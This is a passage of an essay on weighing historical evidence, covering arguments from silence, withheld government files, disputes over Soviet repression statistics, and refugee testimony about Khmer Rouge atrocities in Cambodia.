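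An argument from silence is even weaker when the silence is second-hand. Milstead examines a Victorian argument that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later church historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned them. The argument assumes that Papias would have noticed, recorded and transmitted the fact, and that Eusebius would then have done the same, so it depends on six probabilities instead of three. Even if each is 0.95, the probability of the conclusion rises only from 50 to about 79 per cent, and if each is 0.6 it hardly changes. Someone who infers that a Chinese county's files contain no reports of starvation, because the county's printed gazetteer mentions none, also relies on six probabilities.

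Silence can be strong evidence when a writer meant to record every case and was in a position to know them all. Langlois and Seignobos argue that a province missing from the *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register, did not exist at the time, because the register covered all the provinces. They don't draw the same conclusion from silence about the secret acts of governments or the complaints of the poor, because the authorities stop people from publishing them. They warn that historians who forget this find no record of abuses of power and come to believe in "good old times" when nobody suffered. Brooks calls this kind of silence artificial and notes that comparing earlier and later documents in a series can sometimes expose it.

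### Withheld files

A refusal to release a file is different from silence, because outsiders know or strongly suspect that the file exists. Economists have studied the same situation in markets. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers should expect the worst of a seller who withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin explain the reasoning in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2015).

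In a hypothetical city, restaurants receive hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, which owners may display or hide but cannot fake. If every owner hid the grade, customers would assume the average, 3, and owners with a 4 or a 5 would gain by displaying theirs. Customers would then assume an average of 2 for the rest, so owners with a 3 would display theirs too. Owners with a 2 would follow, leaving only the 1s hidden. By the same logic, a government whose files would clear its name should open them, and if it keeps them closed, they probably contain damaging evidence.

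The argument depends on conditions that often fail. The audience must be able to verify what it sees, disclosure must take little effort or expense, and people must draw the right conclusion from a refusal to disclose. Jin and colleagues tested the last condition in a laboratory. One player knew a number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed it. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more for a high one. Participants played 45 rounds with changing partners and took both roles. The informed players still revealed less than the theory predicts, and most guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden.

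Guesses improved when the researchers told players how often people had disclosed each number. Telling them the average of the disclosed numbers made no difference. Similarly, to interpret a closed file in an archive, a reader needs to know how often the same government closes harmless ones.

Suppose a government that normally opens its files would close the relevant one with probability 0.8 if it were damning and 0.05 if it were harmless. The ratio is 16, so closing the file is strong evidence that it is damning. For a government that closes nearly everything, the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.95. The ratio is then about 1.03, so its refusal to open the file is very weak evidence, almost as weak as its denial.

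Jin and colleagues list reasons why sellers withhold even good news, and some of them apply to governments. Disclosure can be a burden. A firm that reveals a good result may find it harder to explain its silence about a bad one later, and a ministry that opens one police file can expect requests for others. Some sellers avoid collecting information so that nobody can demand it. A government can likewise avoid counting deaths and then truthfully say that it has no figure.

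A closure therefore reveals most when it breaks a pattern. The gaps Tiffert found in the Chinese law journals reveal more than any one closed file at China's Foreign Ministry, because the ministry withdrew most of its archive. The suppression of the 1937 Soviet census also broke a pattern, because the government published results from the censuses before and after it.

Partial release needs the same care. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows one furnace model with the lower lifetime cost. Even if every figure is accurate, the buyer should ask which comparisons the salesman left out. Similarly, forty documents that a government releases about a massacre can all be genuine without being a fair sample of the records.

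### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can measure how often an innocent government would confess to an atrocity. John Lange, another philosopher who analysed the argument from silence, concluded that historians must go on relying on hunches and subjective estimates, as Milstead reports. Milstead responds by trying the strongest and weakest values that a reasonable person could defend. In the example of the admission, raising the chance of a false confession from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the ratio from 50 to 5 and the reader's final probability from 98 per cent to 83. The result for the denial changes less, because both of its probabilities stay near 1 on any realistic view. The method is better at identifying nearly worthless evidence than at producing an exact probability for a disputed event. An AI that used inputs like these to tell a user there was a 98 per cent chance of a massacre would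 be presenting a guess as if it were a measurement.

The formula also limits what a suspicious reader can claim. If a denial is evidence of guilt, a failure to deny must be evidence of innocence. Suppose a guilty government would deny an accusation with probability 0.98 and an innocent one with probability 0.5. A denial then favours guilt by a ratio of about 2, but a failure to deny is 25 times as likely from an innocent government as from a guilty one. Few accusers would accept that a government had cleared itself by saying nothing. If they count denial, silence and confession all as proof of guilt, they have made the accusation untestable, because no response could count against it.

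*Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes that historians keep such claims testable by accepting that their evidence is incomplete and saying specifically what they would expect the missing material to show if it became public. For example, someone who believes that Mao knew of mass starvation by a certain month could name the reports that should be in Mao's files and say which contents would change their mind.

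The 1937 Soviet census shows how such a prediction can be tested. An observer in 1939 who took the census's suppression as a sign of a low count could have predicted a total well below the projections from natural growth. The internal report confirmed this when researchers later saw it. If its total had matched the projections, anyone could have seen that the observer was wrong.

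## Secret official records: the Soviet repression figures

Historians of the Soviet Union have had a rare chance to test whether a police state's secret statistics are reliable. Several published estimates of Stalin's repression decades before they could see the police's own figures. From about 1990 historians could compare the two, and they argued for years over whether to correct the estimates or distrust the files.

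### Estimates made before the archives opened

The early estimates differed widely. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Gulag Accounts*, Jerry Hough of Duke University put deaths in the purge of 1937 to 1939 at between 75,000 and 200,000. The historian Robert Conquest, author of *The Great Terror* (1968), calculated 17 million excess deaths from all causes between 1930 and 1938. In 1995 the historian R. W. Davies compared both men's figures with the new archival data and judged Hough's far too low and Conquest's, overall, far too high.

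The police recorded shooting 681,692 people in 1937 and 1938, more than three times Hough's upper limit, and that figure alone refutes him. Conquest's record is more mixed. *Victims of Stalinism and the Soviet Secret Police* (Wheatcroft, 1999) lists Conquest's original estimates, and *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) gives totals from the files.

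| | Conquest's original estimate | Soviet files |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests, 1937–38 | 7 million | 1.6 million by the security police |
| Prisoners at the end of 1938 | 9 million | 2.0 million |
| Executions, 1937–38 | 1 million | 681,692 |
| Deaths in custody, 1937–38 | 2 million | about 160,000 |

Adding ordinary criminal arrests would bring the first archival figure to about 3.1 million, according to Ellman's *Soviet Repression Statistics* (2002), but that is still less than half of Conquest's figure.

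Conquest's figure for executions came close partly by luck. Memoirs suggested about one execution for every ten arrests, and he applied that ratio to seven million arrests to get 700,000. The files record far fewer arrests, but the number shot equals 43 per cent of the security police's arrests, so his overestimate of arrests and his underestimate of the execution rate nearly cancelled out. His errors about camp deaths compounded each other. He assumed that a third of the six million people arrested and not shot soon died in the camps, but the recorded death rate in the main camps in 1938 was about 7 per cent.

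Some outsiders had made much better estimates. In 1948 the sociologist Nicholas Timasheff used Soviet election data to work out how many adults had lost the vote, and concluded that the camps held no more than two million people. David Dallin, whose own book put the number at ten million, gave the economist Naum Jasny a captured copy of the secret Soviet economic plan for 1941, expecting him to confirm that figure. Jasny concluded that the plan could cover at most 3.5 million forced labourers, and Wheatcroft reports that this conclusion made him unpopular in the United States. The archives later showed about 1.5 million people in the labour camps at the start of 1941, with more in colonies and prisons.

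Timasheff and Jasny both used documents that officials had produced for purposes other than counting prisoners. An official who wanted to hide the size of the camps would have had to alter the voting rolls too.

### Why many historians trusted the files

The Russian historian Viktor Zemskov began publishing the camp figures in 1989. He later worked through records of the Gulag's central secretariat with J. Arch Getty and Gábor Rittersporn. According to Nakonechnyi (2020), in *'Factory of invalids'*, the main argument for believing such records was that they were secret and that officials needed them to run the camps.

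Getty and colleagues also found that the numbers fitted other records. Finance ministry documents and the labour force figures in the Gulag's economic plans implied a similar prisoner population. The prisoner counts in the 1937 and 1939 censuses matched as well.

These checks are useful, but the sources were not fully independent. The NKVD counted its own prisoners for the census, and the finance officials and planners probably relied on its headcounts. Incentives offer some further reassurance, because a camp commandant who exaggerated his numbers might get a bigger budget but also risked a higher production target. The results that Timasheff and Jasny had reached without the files are stronger support.

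Davies and Wheatcroft also checked against population data, which suggest about ten million excess deaths between 1926 and 1939, most of them from famine. Conquest's total of 16 to 18 million fits the censuses only if a great many more babies were born and soon died, and if the 1939 census was even more inflated than most specialists believe.

John Keep, another historian in the debate, took a middle position in 1997. He thought the official data "clearly better than earlier outside estimates" but doubted that they were complete, because the accounting was chaotic and easy to manipulate. There is plenty of evidence for the chaos. The Gulag's medical department recorded 140,000 deaths in custody for 1937 and 1938, while its accounting department recorded 160,000. A 1939 report lists almost twice as many escapes for 1938 as a table compiled a decade later. No agency kept a master list of victims,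 and in February 1938 the Gulag's administrators could not say exactly how many prisoners they had.

### Conquest's case against the files

In *Victims of Stalinism*, Conquest (1997) admitted that his estimates for Kolyma, a camp region in the far north-east, had been too high, but he argued that Wheatcroft trusted the police too much. The totals for executions came from two reports that the security police prepared for Stalin's successors, one in the 1950s and one in 1963. The head of the security ministry's archives introduced the first report by calling its figures "far too low".

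Conquest's best example was Katyn. In the spring of 1940 the NKVD shot thousands of captured Polish officers, many of them in the Katyn forest, and the Soviet government blamed Germany. The 1963 report gives 4,464 executions for 1939 and 1940 together. Conquest put the number killed at Katyn and in similar operations that spring at 25,700, so the report had missed most of the executions in those two years. His opponents agreed that these killings were missing but disagreed about what this implied for the 1937 and 1938 figures. The victims in 1940 came from newly annexed territory, and the police may have counted them separately. Conquest replied that provincial police boards had processed 11,000 of them in the same ordinary way as the victims of 1937.

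Conquest also thought the documents contradicted each other. According to Zemskov's data, 9.8 million people entered the camps between 1939 and 1952, but the 1963 report allows for at most 1.1 million arrests that did not end in execution. The usual reply was that the report covered only political cases. Conquest called this feeble, because on average 37.7 per cent of camp prisoners were there for "counter-revolutionary" offences, so about 3.7 million of those who entered would have been political prisoners.

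This calculation is flawed because the mix of prisoners in a camp at any one time can differ from the mix of people who enter it. Suppose that each year a camp admits one political prisoner for ten years and ten thieves for one year each. After ten years it holds ten of each, so half its prisoners are political, although only one arrival in eleven is. Political prisoners in the Gulag did tend to stay longer, and the police often kept them after their sentences had ended. Courts and police boards sentenced about 1.5 million people for political offences between 1940 and 1952. That is still more than the 1963 report allows, but the gap is far smaller than Conquest thought.

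Another of Conquest's arguments rested on a mistranslation. In March 1947 the interior minister asked for 100,000 people to cover *ubyl'*, or losses, in the camps. The Russian historian Dmitri Volkogonov took the word to mean deaths, and Conquest concluded that the police had disguised 100,000 deaths as releases. Ellman shows that Soviet statisticians used *ubyl'* for any decrease. In 1953 the Gulag recorded an *ubyl'* of 1.6 million prisoners, of whom 1.2 million had left under an amnesty.

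Conquest preferred figures from people close to the Soviet leadership, who spoke of about 20 million arrests and seven million deaths after 1935. Two of them were Sergo Mikoyan, whose father Anastas had served in Stalin's Politburo, and Olga Shatunovskaya, a member of a party commission that reviewed old cases. Ellman looked up the newspaper issue that Conquest cited for Mikoyan and could not find the article. He did find figures of about one million people shot and more than 18.5 million others repressed in Anastas's memoirs, which Sergo edited. Anastas had heard these numbers from Shatunovskaya, so both accounts may come from her. The larger number is close to the number of prison and camp sentences for the whole period from 1934 to 1953, so someone may have applied a sound figure to the wrong years.

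Conquest's claim that the totals were incomplete was better supported. Later Russian researchers found political cases that the 1950s report had left out, including arrests by wartime military counter-intelligence. They raised the number of people sentenced for political offences from about four million to about six million, though their count covered a slightly longer period.

### How a true entry can mislead

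The camp records listed 5.4 million prisoners as freed between 1934 and 1952. The figure surprised many readers, and Conquest saw no reason to accept the category simply because the police had used it. Most of these people probably did leave the camps. Some had served their sentences or been amnestied, and about 975,000 went into the army during the war. But camps also released prisoners because they were about to die.

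The practice began with an order of October 1930 on "unloading" the elderly, invalids and the very ill from the camps. Officials called them "ballast". The government cancelled the order in January 1934 and introduced a similar one that November. New rules in 1942 listed the illnesses that qualified a prisoner for release, and two of these were official terms for starvation. A camp commander who released a starving prisoner saved food and guards, raised the camp's output per head, and kept a death out of its statistics. The statistics mattered because senior officials sometimes investigated camps where many people died. On 2 April 1943 the head of the Gulag forbade camps to count the deaths of released prisoners in their mortality figures.

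In 1942 a woman received a message that a Siberian camp had released her father and that she should collect him. The journey took two months, and he was dead when she arrived. Even if a clerk had accurately recorded his release, a historian would be wrong to count him as a survivor on that basis.

Other categories also hid deaths. Soviet figures for people screened in "filtration" camps after the war show 58 per cent sent home, but that number includes those who died in the camps. Nakonechnyi found from local documents that many prisoners whom a Siberian camp complex reported as escaped in 1933 had in fact died.

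Secrecy did not make camp commanders' figures reliable, because the commanders were deceiving their own superiors, as were the Chinese officials who inflated harvests. Officials' incentives suggest which secret figures deserve more trust. Deaths from hunger could get a commander into trouble, so he had a reason to hide them. In 1937, however, Moscow set regional targets for executions, and some local officials kept shooting people even after the order to stop. Those officials had much less reason to conceal executions, except those that went over the permitted number.

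### Ellman's range for 1937 and 1938

Michael Ellman, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, adjusted the police figures for these weaknesses and gave the result as a range. His count of repression deaths in 1937 and 1938 covers people the police shot and people who died from their treatment in custody. In the middle column below, he assumes that every prisoner released in those years was dead by the end of 1938, and in the last column that a quarter were.

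| | Files taken literally | All released prisoners died | A quarter of them died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot in secret police cases | 682,000 | 850,000 | 850,000 |
| Died in detention | 150,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Additional executions of criminals | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Died after release | 0 | 644,000 | 161,000 |
| Total | 834,000 | 1,699,000 | 1,216,000 |

The 150,000 is the average of the medical and accounting departments' figures. The 2,000 is the amount by which the number of ordinary criminals shot exceeded the usual level. Ellman thought 834,000 was too low because the files omit some killings, understate deaths in detention and exclude people who died soon after release. He therefore used his judgement to raise the minimum to 950,000.

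His figure of 850,000 shootings is also a judgement, but some evidence supports it. In the Soviet republic of Turkmenistan, local police shot about 25 per cent more people than Moscow had authorised. If the true number across the country exceeded the recorded one by the same proportion, it would be about 852,000. But one republic is weak evidence for the whole country, especially since Turkmenistan's purge was unusually savage.

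The largest uncertainty is the fate of the 644,000 released prisoners. Ellman thought it most implausible that they all died. In April 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, reported that more than 60,000 prisoners a month were leaving places of detention, and asked for a programme to bring them back into the workforce. He would hardly have asked for this if most were dying. Ellman also pointed to early 1940, when only three of 54,000 released prisoners left because of illness. That is weaker evidence, because the government had sharply cut medical releases in the summer of 1939.

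Nobody has measured the proportion who died. Ellman chose a quarter, which gives an upper limit of about 1.2 million; a half would give about 1.4 million. His final range is 950,000 to 1.2 million. Davies and Wheatcroft had earlier suggested 1 to 1.5 million, using population data as well as police records.

Conquest estimated 2 to 3 million deaths. Even if every released prisoner had died, Ellman's total would be about 300,000 below the low end of that range. For the total to reach 2 million, the police would have to have killed several hundred thousand more people without leaving evidence in the files historians have seen.

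An AI asked how many people died in the Great Terror could reasonably give Ellman's range, as long as it explained what the range covers. The range leaves out people who survived the camps, the roughly 172,000 Soviet Koreans whom the government deported in 1937, and the millions who had starved a few years earlier. Many disagreements about the number of "Stalin's victims" are about which of these groups to include.

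### What survivors knew

The memoirs and stories that Conquest collected showed that the terror was enormous at a time when some western academics thought it modest. They also led him to a better estimate of executions than his critics expected, even if luck helped.

Survivors' accounts were especially useful for showing what official terms meant. Conquest quoted two cases of camps releasing people who were about to die, and argued from them that the category "freed" could mislead. The totals alone could not have shown this. According to Ellman, Conquest did not seem to know that such releases were official policy.

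Memoirs were much less reliable about numbers. A prisoner could describe his own barracks and perhaps his camp, but he knew the size of the whole system only through rumour. Memoirs also gave a distorted picture of who the prisoners were, because educated people serving political sentences wrote most of them. Ordinary criminals appear in them mostly as a danger to the author. In January 1940 only 1.8 per cent of Gulag prisoners had a higher education, and almost 39 per cent were illiterate or barely literate. People convicted of counter-revolutionary offences made up about a third of camp prisoners in 1939, and a majority only in 1946 and 1947.

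The official categories were unreliable here too. Another 21.7 per cent of prisoners in 1939 were classed as "socially harmful" or "socially dangerous elements", a label the police used for petty criminals, beggars and homeless people, sometimes without accusing them of a particular crime. If they count as victims of political repression, most prisoners were political after all. Conquest mentions about 170 disabled men, some blind or without legs, whom the authorities sent to camps in 1937 on charges such as vagrancy and shot early in 1938. The files would not necessarily list them as political prisoners.

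Survivors' sense that a vast number of people had passed through the camps was also more accurate than it first seemed. A camp that always holds 1,000 prisoners and replaces 300 of them each year will have held about 7,000 people after twenty years. In the Gulag, releases alone came to 20 to 40 per cent of the camp population each year. About 18.75 million prisoners passed through its camps and colonies between 1934 and 1953, although this figure counts some people more than once. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn was wrong to think that the camps held 10 to 12 million people in 1941, though far more people than that were prisoners at some time under Stalin.

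### Later revisions

When Ellman wrote, nobody knew how many prisoners had died soon after their release. The historian Golfo Alexopoulos argued in 2017 that the Gulag released dying prisoners so often that its true death toll was at least six million, compared with about 1.7 million in its own records. A Hoover Institution article makes a similar argument and calls such releases "extraordinarily vast and routine".

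Mikhail Nakonechnyi then searched central and local archives for records of the medical releases. He agrees that camps used these releases to lower their death rates, but finds six million far too high. Alexopoulos had counted prisoners "directed to other places of detention" as probable medical releases, including hundreds of thousands in a single quarter of 1948. Nakonechnyi argues that the phrase referred to transfers within the system. The documented medical releases for all of 1948 number 38,100. As with *ubyl'*, a historian had read a category that mostly recorded prisoners' movements as evidence of hidden deaths.

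His own total also depends on assumptions. He documents 758,443 medical releases between 1941 and 1955, and estimates that there were about a million from 1930 onwards. He then assumes that 85 per cent of those released in the worst years died as a result of their imprisonment, which adds 800,000 to 850,000 deaths and brings the Gulag's toll to about 2.5 million. A death rate of 30 per cent would add 300,000.

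He has good reasons for preferring a high rate in wartime. Many prisoners released then were in the last stages of starvation and often had no food for the journey. Civilian hospitals and homes for invalids took in very few of them. The evidence that the official toll is too low is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement figure. The argument has continued in Nakonechnyi (2022), *The Gulag's "Dead Souls"*, and Nakonechnyi (2024), *Gulag Medical Releases*, which replies to Wheatcroft.

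This research has not settled the figure for 1937 and 1938, because officials destroyed most of the central records of medical releases from the 1930s, but it suggests that Ellman's upper limit was generous. Nakonechnyi's estimates leave roughly 240,000 to 340,000 medical releases for the 1930s and for gaps in the later records. If 161,000 released prisoners died in 1937 and 1938 alone, as Ellman's upper limit assumes, their deaths would equal about half of those releases or more. However, some people who had completed their sentences also died, and nobody has counted them.

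The arrest figures have changed even less. Gulag Online's *The scale of Soviet political terror* lists 936,750 arrests by the security police in 1937 and 638,509 in 1938, and describes its table as incomplete. The two numbers add up to 1,575,259, the total that Getty and colleagues had taken from a 1953 police report. Because the totals match to the last digit, they almost certainly come from the same count.

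## Refugee testimony: Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

From 1975 to 1979, people trying to understand Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge had little evidence except refugees' stories, the regime's radio broadcasts and a few guided visits. They could not compare the stories with police files, as historians of the Gulag eventually could. The visits revealed little. In April 1978, the journalist William Shawcross reported in The New York Review of Books that three Scandinavian ambassadors who had toured the country early that year saw only young people in the empty capital and the fields, and would not guess what had happened to the old.

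### Two collections of accounts

François Ponchaud, a French Catholic priest, probably made the most thorough study of the refugees at the time. He had lived in Cambodia since 1965 and spoke Khmer. In a 1978 note, reprinted in *From the archive: Ponchaud on the Khmer revolution*, he wrote that he had welcomed the Khmer Rouge's victory as the only way out of the country's misery. At first he did not believe the reports of atrocities. He told the Taipei Times (2000) that he changed his mind because there were so many accounts, "and so similar in the details".

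Ponchaud later described his methods to the tribunal that tried the surviving Khmer Rouge leaders. *Walking in Slow Motion* (Kozlovski, 2013) reports that Ponchaud had 94 refugee accounts (about 300 typed pages) and summaries of interviews with about a hundred more people in Paris and Thailand. He checked refugees' stories by repeating them to other refugees. He also tried to correct for class. In a passage quoted in *The Khmer Rouge Canon 1975-1979* (Ear, 1995), Ponchaud says he distrusted people who brought sensational news, spoke French or came from wealthy families, and preferred army privates, peasants and labourers.

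His book did include some educated witnesses. Ponchaud printed the account of a prisoner held with doctors and engineers who had trained in Europe. The guards questioned them about working with "the imperialists". The prisoner named the two villages where a truck left the group on 6 April 1976, half at each. Other refugees could confirm or contradict details like these.

Ponchaud also listened to recordings of Radio Phnom Penh that friends sent him. The broadcasts described mobile work units, children collecting dung for fertiliser, husbands clearing forest far from home, and people working joyfully day and night. The refugees described the same system, but not the joy. The regime had no wish to help its accusers, so the broadcasts were good evidence that the refugees had not invented the long hours and divided families. The broadcasts could not confirm the killings in the same way. In his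 book, published in France in January 1977 and in English as *Cambodia: Year Zero*, Ponchaud argued that the Khmer Rouge were destroying their own people.

John Barron and Anthony Paul, two journalists at Reader's Digest, published *Murder of a Gentle Land* the same year. Paul had done most of their several hundred interviews in camps along the Thai border, using an interpreter and a tape recorder. They also relied on briefings from American officials and foreign embassies. They concluded that at least 1.2 million Cambodians had died because of Khmer Rouge rule by the start of 1977, including 100,000 or more in massacres and executions.

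Shawcross heard some of Paul's tapes before the book appeared and thought the interviews carefully done, but he called the book's commentary "puerile". It suggested that the regime's brutality might stem from the alleged impotence of Khieu Samphan, its head of state, and it barely covered the American bombing of Cambodia before 1975. The book's estimate of deaths rested partly on the assumption that the Khmer Rouge had marked every soldier, civil servant and teacher for execution. A reader could reject that assumption and still take the tapes seriously.

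### The objections of June 1977

Noam Chomsky, a linguist, and Edward Herman, an economist, had opposed the American war in Indochina. On 6 June 1977 they reviewed these two books in *The Nation* alongside a third, *Cambodia: Starvation and Revolution* by George Hildebrand and Gareth Porter, which praised the new government. In *Distortions at Fourth Hand*, Chomsky and Herman (1977) mainly attacked the American press, which they thought publicised communist crimes and ignored the damage American bombing had done.

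They said refugees' reports should be taken seriously but treated with great care. Refugees are frightened and depend on their hosts, so they tend to say what they think a questioner wants to hear. Those who spoke to Westerners or Thais therefore had "a vested interest in reporting atrocities". Many were also repeating what others had told them.

Retelling added more errors. Ponchaud's account was at best second-hand. A review of it by the French journalist Jean Lacouture was third-hand, and American newspapers then based editorials on the review. Chomsky and Herman found mistakes at several of these steps. They called Ponchaud's book "serious and worth reading" but thought he was careless where they could check his claims, and they dismissed Barron and Paul's book as propaganda.

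Chomsky and Herman contrasted these books with the work of unnamed specialists in several journals, who had concluded that executions numbered "at most in the thousands" and were mostly revenge killings in places where the Khmer Rouge had little control. They also cited a letter to *The Economist* in which W. J. Sampson, who had worked as a statistician in Phnom Penh until March 1975, put executions in the hundreds or thousands. Chomsky and Herman thought hunger and disease had caused most other deaths, and that the American war was plausibly to blame for these. They said they did not pretend to know which assessment was true.

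### Corrections that stood and a conclusion that did not

Several of the corrections were sound, or at least raised serious doubts. But most concerned how journalists and reviewers had used the evidence, and none showed that the refugees' general description was false.

| Published claim | Correction or doubt | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in The Washington Post showed forced labour in Cambodia | A Thai intelligence officer had reportedly admitted staging them in Thailand | Whether the Khmer Rouge used forced labour |
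| Nearly everyone leaving Phnom Penh saw the corpses of people the Khmer Rouge had executed | A journalist whom Barron and Paul cited had written that his group saw no corpses | What happened away from the foreigners' route |
| The regime boasted of killing two million people | Lacouture had apparently added war deaths to a Western estimate, and he published a correction | How many people had died |
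| Khieu Samphan admitted the slaughter of a million people | In the reported interview, he said a million had died in the war | How many people the regime had killed |
| Phnom Penh had enough rice for two months | The last premier of the old government put the supply at eight days | Why the Khmer Rouge emptied the city |

The dispute about corpses shows that a foreigner's failure to report deaths could prove little. Ponchaud told the tribunal that he saw no bodies on his journey to the border. But the Khmer Rouge had confined the foreigners to the French embassy for weeks and then driven them out under guard. The historian Ben Kiernan later estimated that 20,000 people died in the evacuation of Phnom Penh, according to Sharp's *Averaging Wrong Answers*, a detailed and hostile study of Chomsky's writing on Cambodia.

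Chomsky and Herman were probably right that Phnom Penh was short of rice. Ponchaud admitted in court that he had estimated the city's supply himself. But a shortage does not show that the Khmer Rouge emptied the city to feed people. In a speech in the autumn of 1977, Pol Pot attributed the evacuation to fear of enemy spy networks, without mentioning hunger, and said the leadership had decided on it in February 1975, two months before victory.

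The interview with Khieu Samphan was even weaker evidence than the table suggests. Shawcross found that other reporters at the conference where it supposedly took place doubted it had happened. The Italian journalist who sold it told him by telephone that it was genuine. Whoever was right, the short exchange was ambiguous, and newspapers had usually misquoted it. An AI could have disregarded the interview without changing its view of the refugees' accounts.

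Shawcross also telephoned Sampson, the statistician. Sampson no longer wanted to estimate executions, but he thought a tenth of the 2.5 million people evacuated from Phnom Penh had died on the roads. That would be 250,000 deaths, more than twelve times Kiernan's later figure. Sampson was evidently guessing, and neither side should have given his letter much weight.

The claim about executions proved badly wrong. After Vietnam overthrew the regime in January 1979, hundreds of thousands of survivors could speak to outsiders, and the files from a single prison, S-21, documented thousands of killings. According to Sharp's *Fun With Milton Bradley*, researchers had located more than 20,000 mass graves by 1999. This evidence covers all of Khmer Rouge rule, including purges after June 1977, so it can't show exactly how wrong the specialists were when Chomsky and Herman cited them. But many of the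 killings that refugees had reported dated from the first weeks after the Khmer Rouge victory.

Chomsky and Herman reasoned that if Ponchaud was careless with quotations they could check, readers should be wary of the interviews they could not check. That is a fair reason for some caution, but another way to check the interviews was to ask other refugees. In an August 1977 letter quoted by Ear, Ponchaud asked Chomsky, "How many Khmer refugees have you interviewed, where, when, in which language?"

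Their argument about motives was also weak, because a wish to please a questioner can explain why people exaggerate but doesn't easily explain why they give different questioners the same details. Ponchaud, who had hoped for a Khmer Rouge victory, and Paul, who worked for an anti-communist magazine, heard much the same things. About 10,000 refugees lived in France, where they no longer depended on Thai officials. Refugees could have copied stories from each other in the camps, so their accounts were not fully independent, but copying was a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

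Chomsky and Herman also applied their scepticism unevenly. They described Hildebrand and Porter's book as carefully documented and based on a wide range of sources. Sharp traced the book's last 50 notes. Of the 43 that concerned the Khmer Rouge regime, 33 led back to the Khmer Rouge themselves and six to the news agency of China, their main foreign ally. The government's own interests were a much stronger reason for caution than any interests the refugees had.

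### What people could know at the time

Chomsky's defenders say critics judge him with evidence he could not have had at the time. One defender, Josh Buermann, accused the critic Sharp of "living in a timewarp" for using books from the 1980s to refute claims from the 1970s. He also pointed out that Ear, another critic, dated the "incontrovertible evidence" to after the Vietnamese invasion.

The principle is right, since a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain has not necessarily made a mistake if it rains. Sharp replies that people in 1977 had plenty of evidence, even if it was not yet beyond dispute. In March of that year the French writer Serge Thion, whom Sharp describes as a radical leftist, wrote in the newspaper *Libération* that doubt was no longer possible about a "blind massacre" that had killed tens or possibly hundreds of thousands of people. Chomsky and Herman cited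 Thion in their review as an observer who knew Cambodia well, but on a different question.

They also named a Swedish journalist, Olle Tolgraven, as someone who denied that there had been wholesale executions. He did say that, but the review omitted his statement, also reported in the Los Angeles Times of 9 May 1975, that there was evidence that the Khmer Rouge had shot people who refused to leave their homes.

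Given the evidence available in mid-1977, Chomsky and Herman were entitled to say that nobody knew the death toll and that the press had made serious mistakes. But the evidence did not support leaving readers with the impression that "thousands at most" was the best-informed estimate of executions. Their book *After the Cataclysm* is harder to defend, since it went to press in 1979, after the regime had fallen. They accepted that the record of atrocities was "substantial and often gruesome", but still treated the refugees' evidence as largely unverifiable when many more refugees were arriving in Thailand.

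### How later researchers used testimony

Kiernan had been one of the sceptics. He disputed an April 1976 report in Time magazine that 500,000 to 600,000 people had died, and he doubted that the leadership was directing the killings. He argued that most atrocity stories came from places where the Khmer Rouge were weak and soldiers disobeyed orders to stop reprisals. A few weeks after the regime fell, he went to Thailand for four months, where he improved his Khmer in a village near the border and spoke to people who had just crossed it.

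Later in 1979 he wrote that he had been "late in realizing the extent of the tragedy". He admitted he had been wrong to treat the regime's brutality simply as a popular reaction to American bombing. His later history, *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996), drew on more than 500 interviews with refugees, other survivors and defectors. It concluded that the state had probably controlled its citizens more closely than any other in history.

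Michael Vickery, another historian of Cambodia, continued to warn against relying on the refugees whom foreigners found easiest to interview. In *Cambodia 1975–1982* (1984) he criticised what he called the "Standard Total View", that extreme hunger and killing had been much the same everywhere throughout the period. He argued that this view relied too often on educated townspeople. The Khmer Rouge treated the "new people", whom they had driven from the cities, worse than the "base people", who had lived in the countryside under their control. Many of the townspeople who escaped had also lived in the north-west, near Thailand, where conditions were especially harsh.

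Ponchaud had anticipated that refugees' class might skew their accounts, but not that where they had lived might too. He told the tribunal that he had assumed people were treated the same across the country and later learned that they were not. According to Kozlovski, he also said that his information came only from Battambang, a north-western province. He was probably understating the range of his sources, because in February 1978 he had described interviews with forty recent refugees from eight provinces.

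Vickery's warning applies more to the size and causes of the disaster than to whether it happened. Even his own estimate of 750,000 deaths, which Ear lists among the lower ones, is catastrophic. Regional differences do not show that local commanders were acting alone, because the leadership, as Sharp points out, ordered purges of particular regions, which would have made conditions vary. Kiernan rejected Vickery's theory that the violence came from a peasant revolution.

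Researchers need to interview refugees across regions and classes because a sample drawn mostly from one group can distort estimates of how many people died. Suppose a third of the population came from the towns and lost 30 per cent of their relatives, while villagers lost 15 per cent. The average loss would be 20 per cent, but if nine in ten interviewees came from the towns, the average among interviewees would be 28.5 per cent. Researchers can correct for this only if they record where each person lived and how the Khmer Rouge classified them.

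Later researchers also asked survivors what had happened to particular relatives. A woman who says that thousands died in her district is probably repeating an estimate. If she names her four brothers and says when and how each died, she is much more likely to know, and a cousin interviewed elsewhere can confirm her account. The method can still miscount deaths, because two sisters may both report the same dead brother, and families in which everyone died have nobody left to report them.

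Interviewers also need to separate what a witness saw from what the witness heard. Ponchaud's evidence about a massacre at Thipdey mountain, in Battambang, shows the difference. *Ghost Country* (Kozlovski, 2013) reports Ponchaud's account of a survivor who had been one of a group of officers from the old army. The Khmer Rouge told the officers to put on their uniforms to welcome Prince Sihanouk, the former head of state, then drove them to the mountain and shot them. The survivor escaped wounded. About six months later, Ponchaud met another refugee who had crossed the mountain and seen bodies and skulls.

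The second refugee had not seen the shooting but had seen its apparent results, so his account supported the first without simply repeating it. Ponchaud said he had four witnesses in all and put the number killed at 380. The number is less certain than the massacre itself, because a wounded man running away is unlikely to have counted the dead. Defence lawyers at the tribunal objected that Ponchaud was relaying other people's stories and that some of his evidence was third-hand. Judges and historians could have assessed this objection better with his tapes, but he had thrown them away.

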